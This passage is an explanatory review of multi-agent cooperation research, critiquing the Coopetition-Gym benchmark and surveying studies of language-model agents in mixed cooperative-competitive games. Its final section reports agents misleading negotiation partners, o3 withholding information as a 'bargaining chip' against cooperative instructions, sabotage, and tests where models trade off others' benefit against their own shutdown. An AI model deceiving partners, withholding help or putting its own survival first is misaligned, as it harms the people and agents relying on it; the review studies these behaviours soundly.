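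IPPO may have done poorly because its agents started with too narrow a range of actions. Pant and Yu trained both algorithms with the software library Stable-Baselines3. By default, the library's version of PPO, the method behind IPPO, starts with actions within a few units of zero, while the method behind ISAC starts with actions spread over the whole permitted range. Unless Pant and Yu rescaled the actions, IPPO's agents would rarely have tried a contribution of 50, so they would have had little chance to learn what it would earn.

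In the reciprocity games, a simple program that copies its partner's last contribution beat 12 of the 16 learning algorithms. Coopetition-Gym reports an earlier benchmark of 760 experiments on ten games, in which a simple program that always contributed half its endowment beat every learning algorithm.

### When the reward changes the winner

In the App Store game, the best independent algorithm beat the best one with shared training by 8.1 percent under the private reward, but trailed it by 1.7 percent under the integrated reward and by 3.5 percent under the cooperative reward. This reversal would not appear in a study that used only the integrated reward. One passage of Pant and Yu's text again describes the opposite pattern.

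Pant and Yu report that the leading kind of algorithm changed between the private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 games. If chance alone decided the leader each time, it would change in about 10. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the reward matters. In 9 of the 11 games, the lead passed from independent to shared training when the reward included partners' payoffs. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time.

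A shift in this direction makes sense because a reward that includes partners' payoffs depends more on their actions, which a shared critic receives as input. The size of the rewards probably doesn't fully explain the shift, since the cooperative reward is an average and so is about as large as the private one. But the evidence for a general pattern is modest, and Pant and Yu don't give confidence intervals for the individual games.

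### Beating the best fixed contribution

In all five collective-action games, ISAC earned more than Pant and Yu's estimate of the most that agents could earn by contributing the same amount in every round. The margin ranged from 0.62 to 1.29 percent and was positive for every seed.

Varying contributions could produce a small gain like this. In a game with loyalty, a contribution also raises rewards in later rounds, so an early contribution affects more rounds than a late one. Agents might therefore do best by contributing more at first and less near the end.

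However, whether ISAC beats the best fixed contribution depends on which of Pant and Yu's tables is right. One table implies that the best fixed contribution earns an average of 1,260,179 across the five games, and another gives 1,295,480. ISAC averages about 1,272,000 in both, which is about 1 percent more than the first figure and almost 2 percent less than the second.

Pant and Yu say that ISAC achieved this without any explicit cooperation signal. But its agents trained on the integrated reward, which rises when their partners do well. Pant and Yu also say that several algorithms cooperated more under the private reward than selfish agents would. That would be more surprising, but they give no figures for it.

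The agents' contributions are also hard to interpret. Pant and Yu report that ISAC's agents settled at 35 to 45 percent of the maximum and call this "implicit cooperation". With the published payoff, selfish agents in a team of four would contribute 68 percent, more than ISAC's agents did. Coopetition-Gym's page on the team production game instead lists the selfish contribution as 6.8 out of 50 (14 percent) and the best contribution for the team as 18.4 (37 percent).

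The second set of figures fits the results better. Under the published payoff, a team of four earns the most when everyone contributes the maximum, so agents contributing around 40 percent couldn't come close to the best return. The software probably uses a different payoff. If so, ISAC's agents learned to contribute roughly the best amount for the team, as their reward encouraged.

### How much does interdependence contribute?

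Pant and Yu also estimate how much of each algorithm's return comes from the weights on partners' payoffs:

contribution = (integrated return − private return) / integrated return.

The median was 59.7 percent in the collective-action games, 30.9 percent in the interdependence games, 29.2 percent in the reciprocity games and 24.2 percent in the trust games. If each return counts the reward that the agents trained on, the measure can be large even when their behaviour doesn't change, so these figures may not be evidence that interdependence has a large effect on what agents learn.

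Suppose two agents each earn 100 and give full weight to each other's payoffs. Each has a private return of 100 and an integrated return of 200, so the measure is 50 percent even though their behavior has not changed. For n agents with equal earnings, the measure is 1 − 1/n, or 75 percent for four agents. Pant and Yu report that the contribution in the collective-action games grows with the number of agents approximately as 1 − 1/n, as expected from this calculation.

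The measure could be misleading. In the basic S-LCD game, it would attribute 43 percent of the return to interdependence, although the weights raise the two firms' combined private payoff by only 0.3 percent, from 296.0 to 296.8. This is because each firm's integrated reward also counts most of its partner's payoff, which brings the sum of the two rewards to about 519.

Whether this criticism applies depends on how Pant and Yu recorded the returns. The standard evaluation code in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* adds up the agents' rewards, so the returns would depend on which reward was used. But in a side experiment on the Apache game, the first recorded returns were identical under all three rewards, which suggests a common scale. The agents hadn't yet learned anything, so they probably behaved the same way under each reward, but their returns should still have differed if they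 counted different rewards. If the main study recorded every return on a common scale, differences in the returns would reflect real changes in behaviour.

The uncertainty also affects how to interpret low scores. Four algorithms, including IPPO, had medians below 20 percent, and Pant and Yu conclude that the reward hardly affected what these algorithms learned. That follows only if the returns are on the same scale. Otherwise, an algorithm that ignored the change in reward would still score about 43 percent in a game like S-LCD.

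Researchers could settle the matter by applying the measure to a program that always contributes half its endowment. That program can't respond to the reward, so any score above zero would come from how the measure is calculated. A better test would be to compare the private payoffs of agents trained on each reward.

Pant and Yu also propose that a higher weight acts like greater certainty about how a partner will behave. Their evidence is that returns varied more between seeds when they removed the weights, especially in the collective-action games. But a weight determines how much an agent values its partner's payoff, and an agent can value that payoff highly without knowing what its partner will do.

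### Training failures

Some training runs failed because the calculations broke down. The software then returned NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer gives when a calculation has no valid numerical result. Most of these failures involved three related algorithms in the Apache game, where Pant and Yu trained each algorithm with 13 seeds per reward:

| Algorithm | Failed with private reward | Failed with integrated reward | Failed with cooperative reward |
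|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| MATD3 | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| M3DDPG | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

These algorithms also fail when the reward leaves out partners' payoffs. Pant and Yu tested this in 135 shorter runs, which covered all three rewards and critic learning rates (how far each update changes the critic) down to a hundredth of the default. Every run failed at step 120, including those with the private reward.

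The failure can therefore happen without the private reward, although the reward affects which of the longer runs survive. Pant and Yu suggest that the longer runs did better with the reward because they gathered more experience before the first update, but elsewhere they say they haven't identified the cause. An agent whose calculations have failed has no strategy, so these results can't show whether it would have cooperated.

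Pant and Yu leave failed runs out of the rankings, but those runs can still distort comparisons of cooperation because returns in the Apache game are far larger than in the other collective-action games. ISAC averages about 1.27 million over the five games but only about 206,000 over the other four. An algorithm that matched ISAC in those four but failed in the Apache game would appear to earn less than a sixth as much.

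MASAC's results may have a similar problem. Of its 140 runs in the collective-action games, 14 failed, on average 83 percent of the way through training. Before failing, their returns were more than five times those of the stable runs. Leaving out the failed runs could therefore lower MASAC's average and account for part of ISAC's lead.

Other runs produced valid numbers, but the results varied widely between seeds. When Pant and Yu added seeds for the platform game, the average returns of four algorithms were 59 to 93 percent lower than with the original seeds. The returns appeared to form two groups, one around 3,000 and the other between about 42,000 and 117,000. A statistical test supported this pattern for MADDPG and MATD3. However, the test combined runs with different rewards, so the two groups may be partly due to the reward as well as luck. In either case, seven seeds were too few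 for a reliable average in this game.

One result may be a genuine failure to cooperate. In the negotiation game, three of MASAC's seven runs with the private reward ended with returns between −14,736 and −6,223, compared with about 24,000 for the integrated reward. Agents receive a penalty when they break an agreement, so repeated breaches could explain the losses, but researchers would need to examine what the agents did to confirm this.

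### The behavioural audit

Pant and Yu also ran a behavioural audit to find out whether an agent could gain by exploiting its partners. They describe it as a way to examine trained policies before using them in business, but in the audit, scripts rather than the trained agents chose all the actions.

In the first part of the audit, all agents contribute the same percentage of their endowments. One agent then halves its contribution while the others continue as before. The audit classifies the change as exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. Pant and Yu repeated this test for 18 algorithms and simple programs. Within each game, the results were necessarily identical, because the contributions were scripted and didn't depend on what the algorithms had learned. The test can reveal an opportunity for exploitation in a game, but it can't show whether a trained agent would take it.

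In the second part, all agents start by contributing half, and one agent then withdraws its contribution according to a script. Sudden late withdrawal was not exploitative in any of the 504 tests. Gradual withdrawal over the last fifth of the episode benefited that agent in 6 of the 20 games, by at most 0.41 percent of the usual return.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because withdrawing completely is often a poor way to exploit a partner. In the basic S-LCD game with equal shares, two firms that each contribute 50 have private payoffs of about 144.9. If one firm cuts its contribution to 0, its payoff falls to 100, since it also loses the value it would have created by itself. If it cuts its contribution only to 25, its payoff rises to about 151.7, while its partner's falls by 4.8. Only the gradual reduction was profitable, perhaps because it passed through partial cuts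 like this one, which a sudden switch to zero skips.

Pant and Yu also cite the audit as evidence that ISAC didn't beat the best fixed contribution by exploiting the timing of its actions. But the scripts didn't reproduce ISAC's behaviour, so they can't rule out that it did.

A more informative test would keep a trained agent's policy fixed and pair it with a new agent that learns to maximize its own payoff. If the new agent exploited the trained one, it would earn more, and the trained agent less, than when both used the original policy. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the returns of agents entered in a contest on Melting Pot, the collection of grid-world games, with those of the other agents in the same games. A similar comparison in Coopetition-Gym would show whether agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves also protect their own payoffs against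 a selfish partner.

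## How well do the simulated ventures match the real ones?

Pant and Yu scored four of their twenty games against real cases, and the games received between 82 and 98 percent of the available points. The scores show that someone can adjust the equations to resemble a known case. They are weak evidence that the equations explain the case, because Pant and Yu chose some of the numbers based on the resulting scores. A model of S-LCD without interdependence would also pass the check Pant and Yu discuss most.

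| Case | Agents | Length of the game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LCD | 2 | 40 quarters | 58/60 or 59/60 |
| Renault–Nissan alliance | 2 | 60 quarters | 49/60 |
| Apache web server | 5 | 60 months | 52/60 |
| Apple's App Store | 3 | 66 quarters | 43/51 or 48/55 |

### The other three cases

Renault bought its stake in Nissan in 1999, when Nissan was in an acute financial crisis, and sent a team led by Carlos Ghosn to turn it around. From 2005 to 2017 the two companies shared vehicle platforms and purchasing. Ghosn's arrest in late 2018 set off a crisis over how to govern the alliance, and the partners renegotiated its terms.

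Volunteers have developed the Apache web server for more than thirty years without relying on pay. The game models what keeps them contributing. Pant and Yu compared the game with records of code changes, mailing-list archives and the governance records of the Apache Software Foundation.

The App Store game has one agent for Apple, one for a developer in roughly the top 1 percent by revenue, and one for a marginal developer. Apple's standard commission is 30 percent, with a 15 percent rate for small businesses and for subscriptions in their second year. Pant and Yu divide the years from 2008 to 2024 into five phases: symbiosis, maturation, tension, crisis and adjustment.

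The App Store game's 66 quarters cover those years, but the other games fit their histories less well. The Renault-Nissan game runs for 60 quarters from 1999, so it ends around the start of 2014, almost five years before Ghosn's arrest, although it is supposed to include the crisis that followed. The S-LCD game runs for 40 quarters, or ten years, but the venture lasted less than eight.

### How the scoring works

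Pant and Yu describe a rubric of 60 items, each recording whether some feature of the simulation agrees with the historical record. Two analysts coded the items independently, but Pant and Yu give no figure for how often the analysts agreed. If the analysts disagreed on one item in five, 12 of the 60 points would be in dispute, which is as large as the gap between the two versions of the S-LCD model that Pant and Yu compared.

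Those two versions differ in how a firm's contribution turns into value. One uses the logarithm, as in the S-LCD game described earlier. The other is a power function, in which a contribution of a creates a^0.75. In the October 2025 version of their first report, Pant and Yu published three of the ranges they used for scoring:

| Check | Accepted range | Logarithm | Power function |
|---|---|---|---|
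| Contribution before adding interdependence | 20 to 60 | 22.9 | 53.9 |
| Increase after adding it | 20% to 100% | 16.7% | 53.5% |
| Decrease in a "what if" version with more competitive pressure | 5% to 25% | 4.9% | 13.0% |
| **Total score** | up to 60 | 45 | 30 |

The first check is easy to pass because the modeller can change the result by adjusting θ (theta), the scale parameter of the logarithmic function. Pant and Yu tried values of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Only the last two put the starting contribution above 20. They chose 20, which had the highest score.

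The third check is more demanding because the model has to respond correctly when circumstances change. But the correct response is hard to determine. Pant and Yu took the range from business case analyses, which can't include observations of what Samsung and Sony would have done in a venture that never existed.

The power function falls within all three ranges and the logarithm within only one, yet the logarithm scored 15 points higher. It may have done better on other items. The printed power function also gives contributions of about 0.54 and 0.83, a hundredth of the reported 53.9 and 82.8, so the reported figures are probably percentages of an endowment of 1. With S-LCD's endowment of 100, a firm would contribute only about half a percent of its resources, which would fail the first check.

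### Why the scores changed

In a later version of the report, Pant and Yu give the logarithm 58 points and the power function 46. The logarithmic model's average contribution hardly changed, from 26.7 in October to 26.87 in the later version, so most of its 13-point gain must come from changes in the scoring.

Pant and Yu call the later method "strict historical alignment scoring" and say that it penalises unrealistic increases in cooperation. They say the power function scored lower than the logarithm mainly because its contributions rose by 166 percent, when the documented range for S-LCD was 15 to 50 percent. Contributions under the logarithm rose by 41 percent, which is within that range.

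The accepted range and the starting point had both changed since October. The range had been 20 to 100 percent. The October figures compare the final contributions with those of selfish firms that already benefit from synergy, while the later 41 percent starts from firms with no synergy. The new starting point also explains the power function's jump. With synergy at the October strength of 0.5, its equations give an increase of 160 to 170 percent from the new starting point, depending on whether D takes the exact estimates (0.86 and 0.64) or the rounded ones from Pant and Yu's experiments (0.8 and 0.6).

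With the October range and starting point, only the power function passes this check. If either or both are changed, only the logarithm passes. There may be good reasons for the new choices, but a result that depends on them can't show which function describes S-LCD better.

It is also unclear what the historical range measures. Pant and Yu say it reflects how production ramped up after the venture began. A new factory makes more panels in its second year because its machines are running, regardless of the relationship between its owners. The model's 41 percent, by contrast, comes from comparing two hypothetical pairs of firms at a single moment.

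Pant and Yu say S-LCD's score rose from 58 to 59 because they refined one criterion, on how cooperation develops, while the report was under peer review for a 2026 conference. In the footnote explaining this change, they write that the earlier preprint also reported 59, but the preprint reports 58. One of their tables lists 58/60 as 98.3 percent, which is the percentage for 59/60.

For the App Store, Pant and Yu report 43 out of 51 "applicable" points in April 2026 and 48 out of 55 a month later. They don't explain the change. Four more points were available but five more were earned, so at least one of the original items must have scored higher the second time. Leaving out items that don't apply is reasonable, but it matters who decides which items those are, and when. If the full rubric has 60 points, the first score is 72 percent of the full rubric, compared with 84 percent of the applicable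 points.

### Would a simpler model score as well?

The S-LCD model needs at least 13 numbers. Analysts estimated 11 of them by judging how important five needs were, how hard it would be to replace the partner for each, and how the firms would split the synergy. Pant and Yu acknowledge that these estimates involve substantial judgement, and the analysts made them knowing how the venture had turned out. Pant and Yu set the other two numbers, θ and the strength of the synergy, by trying different values and keeping the ones that scored best. They chose the form of the function the same way, after a variant with quadratic costs had scored only 20.

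A model with that many adjustable numbers should do well on the case it was adjusted to. The basic game is also static, so each setting produces only one contribution from Samsung and one from Sony. Many of the 60 points must therefore depend on the same few results, which may be why a single unrealistic increase could account for most of a 12-point gap.

Checking whether contributions rise by 15 to 50 percent doesn't test the model's central idea, that dependence makes firms contribute more. If both firms are purely selfish, with a D of 0, synergy alone raises their contributions from 19.0 to 22.9, or by 20 percent, which is inside the range. If the firms have equal shares and depend on each other equally, every value of D from 0 to 0.98 passes. The check also can't distinguish between the published estimates for Sony, 0.86 and 0.40, at most one of which can be right.

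The trust model that Pant and Yu fitted to Renault–Nissan could probably be simpler too. They measured how seven parameters affected four outcomes, such as how far trust recovers after a violation. The outcomes depended mostly on the rates at which trust builds and erodes. The strength of reciprocity and the sensitivity to a partner's behaviour had almost no effect on any of them.

The modellers also put the crisis into the Renault–Nissan simulation themselves, as four quarters of serious violations. A simple rule that trust was high until Ghosn's arrest and low for some years afterwards would reproduce much of the same history. The trust model's 49 points support its equations only if it scores clearly higher than that rule.

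### Do the scores apply to the games?

The score of 49/60 for the Renault–Nissan game seems to come from an earlier simulation, so it is little evidence of what a learning algorithm would do. Pant and Yu write that it measures how well the behaviour of trained agents matches the historical record. But they had already reported it for the trust model in October 2025, and the table of scores in the Coopetition-Gym paper gives that earlier validation as its source.

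The game may not use the same mechanism. Coopetition-Gym places Renault–Nissan in the interdependence group. According to Pant and Yu, relationships in that group's games don't change with the agents' actions. But in the game's description, trust varies between phases.

S-LCD has the opposite problem. The game is in the trust group, and Pant and Yu say that interdependence and trust are both necessary to reproduce how the venture developed. But the model that scored 58 (97 percent) was the static one, which doesn't include trust. If trust is necessary, the rubric behind that score doesn't measure how the venture developed.

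### Thousands of trials, one venture

Pant and Yu also report more than 22,000 simulated trials, with a p-value below 0.001 and effect sizes of 9.87 and 13.99. They measure effect size with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individual results vary). Researchers who study people usually call 0.8 large.

In a simulation, the researchers decide how much the results vary. Some of Pant and Yu's trials changed the parameters at random by up to 15 percent. Suppose contributions average 19 in one condition and 27 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Cohen's d is then 10. If the researchers halve the random changes, the standard deviation drops to about 0.4 and d rises to about 20, without any new evidence about Samsung or Sony.

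The p-value has the same weakness. It is used to judge whether the difference between two sets of simulations could be due to chance, and running more simulations will make almost any difference significant, even though S-LCD happened only once. The trials do show that small errors in the parameters don't change the results much, which is useful when the parameters are rough judgements.

Other checks test whether the equations behave as designed. Pant and Yu ran their reciprocity model with 15,625 combinations of parameters and set a pass mark for each of several behaviours. Agents forgave a partner in 87.9 percent of combinations, against a pass mark of 80 percent, so that check could have failed. Reactions stayed within bounds in every combination, but the function that produces them never goes above 1 or below −1, so a failure would have revealed a programming error.

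### Fitting the game with two choices

Pant and Yu also fitted the version of S-LCD in which agents choose how much to appropriate. They set five targets to represent the venture's history: trust of 0.85 early on, 0.85 in the middle, 0.3 late in the venture and 0 at the end, and appropriation of 0.3 at the end. They then searched for the trust restoration rate (κ) and the appropriation exponent (ξ) that came closest to these targets.

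The best fit had a κ of 0.100 and a ξ of 5.00, with a remaining error of 0.068. That κ was the lowest value the search allowed, so an even lower one might fit better. Pant and Yu then held κ and ξ fixed and adjusted the remaining parameters to match the whole path.

The paper describes the result as an existence proof, meaning that the game can reach the targets with some settings, and says that it doesn't validate the default settings. That description is fair, because with two parameters and then several more to adjust, it is unsurprising that the game could come close to five numbers.

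The targets may also be historically inaccurate. Nobody measured trust or appropriation at S-LCD, so the five numbers are interpretations. A final trust of 0 suggests a complete breakdown, but Sony kept buying panels from Samsung after selling its shares in the venture.

### What Pant and Yu claim for the cases

Pant and Yu call all four cases "existence proofs". They warn that the cases are retrospective, not predictions or a representative sample, and that each follows a single path through the possible settings. They also note that adding up a firm's dependencies ignores how those dependencies interact, and that companies shouldn't treat the games as permission to use trained agents in real business. These limits are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, where Pant and Yu say the four cases establish that the games capture "empirically observable coopetitive dynamics".

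### A test that could fail

The easiest test would be to run the S-LCD model with Renault–Nissan's parameters and score it against S-LCD's history. If it still earned around 55 points, the rubric would be rewarding features that most alliances share. Pant and Yu mention a "discrimination" analysis, but it concerns whether the parameters distinguish "four reward configurations" (the package has three), and they report no scores for wrong parameters.

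For a harder test, analysts could set every parameter from documents dated before 2008, publish the rubric, and then predict how much each partner would invest in S-LCD until 2011. The prediction would have to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that investment stays at its recent level. The model would probably fail to predict Sony's exit, because it has no variable for panel prices.

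The best test would use many ventures and a prediction that distinguishes this model from others. That prediction could be about what happens when a partner finds another supplier. Under the published equations, Sony's contribution would fall in that case, but Pant and Yu report that it rises, so they would first have to settle which result the model predicts.

Suppose the prediction is that spending falls when one partner in a joint venture gains a new supplier. Researchers could find 40 ventures where this happened and match each with a similar venture where neither partner gained one. People who don't know the prediction would record each partner's spending from company accounts. If new suppliers made no difference, spending would fall further in the venture with the new supplier in about 20 of the 40 pairs. Chance alone would produce 27 or more such pairs only about 2 percent of the time,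 so the researchers could announce in advance that the prediction fails if there are fewer than 27.

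## How do language-model agents behave when they must both cooperate and compete?

Language-model agents rarely cooperate in a one-off dilemma when told to maximise their own score. With binding contracts, the same agents get about four-fifths of the possible gain from cooperating. A language-model agent is a program in which a model like those behind chatbots reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. Unlike the learning agents in Coopetition-Gym, it doesn't practise a game over thousands of rounds. Its earlier training and written instructions shape its actions, so its behaviour can also depend on how researchers word the game.

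Most studies of these agents don't use the word coopetition, but each of the following seven tests a part of it:

- *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers alliances between players who all want to win the same game.
- *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) covers cooperation within and between competing teams.
- *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules that could keep selfish partners cooperating.
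- *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers how agents divide what they earn together.
- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) covers sharing information when sharing costs nothing.
- *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) covers helping others at a risk to one's own survival.
- *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) covers why an agent helps another: for the other's sake or for its own later advantage.

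### Alliances among rivals

Cooperate to Compete is a simplified version of the board game Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to reach its goal wins. Each turn, a player can attack its neighbours, place up to two troops on other players' territories to help them, and open one private negotiation, though the game doesn't enforce any deals.

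O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 people from their university, who played 82 games, each against three agents. They then ran agent-only games from the same starting positions. The agents used six models of varying strength. People won 41.5 percent of their games, the average agent won 22.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6 percent.

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
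|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Commitments kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(One passage gives the first figure for people as 83.5 percent, but the introduction and the detailed results both give 73.5.) People drove harder bargains. They promised troops in about one of every 16 deals and were promised troops in about one of every three. O'Neill and colleagues also call people significantly less reliable than the agents, but the difference is statistically clear only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

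Gemini kept the most commitments but misled its partners in 31.2 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent for the average agent. Another model produced these figures by reading the agents' private notes. An agent can both keep commitments and mislead, for example by honoring a promise not to attack while hiding that it wants the same region as its ally.

Alliances matter in this game. When O'Neill and colleagues barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. Prompts to bargain harder or to seek more troops each raised the win rate to 30.9 percent, and a prompt to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 percent. The evidence for each change is modest, because the lowest p-value was 0.013 and a strict correction for testing five changes would require one below 0.01.

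The prompts also can't raise every player's win rate at once. Only one player wins each game, so if all four used the same prompt, their win rates would still average 25%. An alliance in this game changes who wins but creates no value for the players as a group.

### Teams that compete with other teams

Tonini and Galke had six copies of the same model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in three kinds of tournament. In the first, everyone played everyone for the highest personal score. In the second, the players formed two teams of three and met only members of the other team, with the goal of the highest team score. In the third, they played both teammates and rivals, with both goals. The table shows how often three small open models cooperated:

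| Model | Individuals | Rival teams only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated more in the third tournament than in the others, mainly because teammates cooperated with each other. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups can strengthen cooperation when members also meet repeatedly, as a 2024 theory proposes for people.

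A simpler explanation is that an agent with the goal of raising its team's score should cooperate with teammates whether or not there is a rival team. According to the prompt, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner gets nothing. Two teammates therefore add 6 to the team score if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. The second tournament couldn't test this explanation because teammates never played each other. A tournament with a team goal but no rival team would distinguish between the two explanations.

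Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of each match in the third tournament, when they had no information yet about which team their opponent was on. But two of each player's five opponents were teammates, so the team goal gave agents some reason to cooperate even without that information. Cogito cooperated the most overall but did worst on questions about the game. Tonini and Galke suspect its cooperation came more from habit than from strategy.

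### Rules that support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They prompted every model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels. With no added rules, the five newer models defected almost every time, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

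They then added one rule at a time:

- Repetition: the same partners play again with a probability of 80 percent after each round.
- Reputation: partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. A second version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: an agent can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
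- Contracts: agents can agree on binding payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the table, 0 percent is what the agents would earn if everyone defected, and 100 percent is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher scores gradually replace the others.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
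|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, longer records | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts do well because they can make cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while its partner earns 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each agent now does best by cooperating, so it doesn't have to trust its partner or predict its partner's choice.

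A group also needs only one agent that can write a good contract, because every agent proposes one and the group votes on which to use. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposals would have made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case and better in some. In the trust game, most models managed this in only 50 to 67 percent of their proposals.

Repeated play encourages cooperation because agents can retaliate against a partner who defects. With an 80 percent chance of another round, a match lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, an agent earns 10 points on average by always cooperating and 7 by always defecting. When partners change, the victim can't retaliate, so strangers have to punish the defector. They also have to judge whether a past defection was exploitation or a deserved punishment.

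The models used reputation poorly. In two of the games, all but the Gemini models defected in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds, before anyone had a record. Agents then defected against 80 to 100 percent of partners that had defected in the previous round, so early defections could spread through the group. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation with the longer records can sustain full cooperation in theory, so the poor results reflect how the models played.

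The gains from contracts were unequal. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without step-by-step reasoning scored 114 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 percent. Gemini earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated and split the gains equally. The extra could have come from payments in its favour or from defecting against agents that cooperated.

These contracts were also easier to enforce than most agreements between firms, because the game observed every action perfectly and made the payments automatically.

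### Dividing what the agents earn

Hua and colleagues illustrate the problem of dividing joint value with two agents in a locked room. One has to pull a lever, at a cost of 1, so that the other can leave through the door and earn 10. A selfish agent won't pull the lever unless the other pays it. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off than no deal, so they have to agree on an amount. A payment of 5.5 splits the gain of 9 evenly, leaving each agent with 4.5, which is also its Shapley value.

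Shapley-Coop is a set of prompts that helps agents reach such a figure. The agents exchange offers in a fixed format. Before acting, each agent considers whether its action will help or harm the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, each estimates how much it contributed, and they negotiate the final division.

In the locked room, DeepSeek-V3 agents consistently failed without negotiation and cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. When given only the first-stage prompts, they cooperated, but often on unequal terms. With the full set of prompts, they split the gain almost evenly.

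The formula that Hua and colleagues print for the last stage gives an agent's added value, not its Shapley value, because it averages the same number over every possible group. That number is how much the full group would lose without the agent, which is only a ceiling on what the agent can claim. In the locked room, each agent would claim 9, or 18 in total, when there is only 9 to divide. The agents' even split must therefore have come from negotiation or from a different calculation.

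A harder test used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. For a simple health calculator, the technology officer received 25 percent of the reward, although its contribution was 5 to 12 percent by a standard project-management measure. The programmer also received 25 percent, but its contribution was 31 to 47 percent by the same measure. Hua and colleagues consider the overall match between rewards and contributions strong. They call the rewards "human-assigned" at one point, so it is unclear whether the agents set them.

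The prompts tell agents to base payments on contributions, so the experiments show that agents can follow a rule for dividing value, but not whether self-interested agents would choose it, especially if another rule would pay them more.

### Sharing when it costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues removed the conflict of interest almost entirely. Ten copies of the same model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent kept its own copy of any piece it sent, lost nothing by sending it, and gained nothing by withholding it. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

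To find out why groups failed, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. If the software makes all the requests, poor results should mean that agents aren't sharing. If the software answers all the requests, poor results should mean that agents are bad at asking for information or finishing tasks. The table shows the tasks completed by six of the eight models, as a percentage of what a simple cooperative program achieved:

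| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini mainly failed to cooperate. The evidence is strongest for o3. In a keyword search, 39 percent of its private notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, and o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece of information shared almost tripled o3's output.

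The evidence that o3-mini withheld help is weaker. It answered 95 percent of requests when nothing was automated, and its notes contained almost no talk of withholding. With automatic requests, it submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it could have finished, down from 95 percent. Submitting a finished task doesn't involve helping others, so the number of requests may have overwhelmed it. GPT-5 mini probably had a mixture of problems, since its output rose by 75 percent with the bonus but by 99 percent with explicit instructions to request, send and submit.

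### Helping another agent survive

In Hansen and colleagues' Energy Society, five small open models lose energy with every word they generate, and the larger ones lose more per word. They earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions, and agents that correctly answer the same question split its reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

No agent donated when its goal was to maximise its own energy. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one of the smallest models spent 29 percent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so on average the donations reduced the group's total.

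Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless for everyone. Only one model did this, four times, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because sabotage used energy and gave the saboteur nothing directly, so a purely selfish agent would usually avoid it too.

Perrault and Wilder used a similar threat to study motives in three newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model has a balance of credits, pays 10 per round to keep running, and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work for itself and another model. In one example, a model with 9 credits can earn 1 and survive, or earn nothing and shut down while the other model receives 100.

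If a model helps more when future partners will see its choices, it may be helping to get something in return. It is more likely to be acting for the other model's sake if it helps just as much when nobody will know. Perrault and Wilder also varied how they described the other model.

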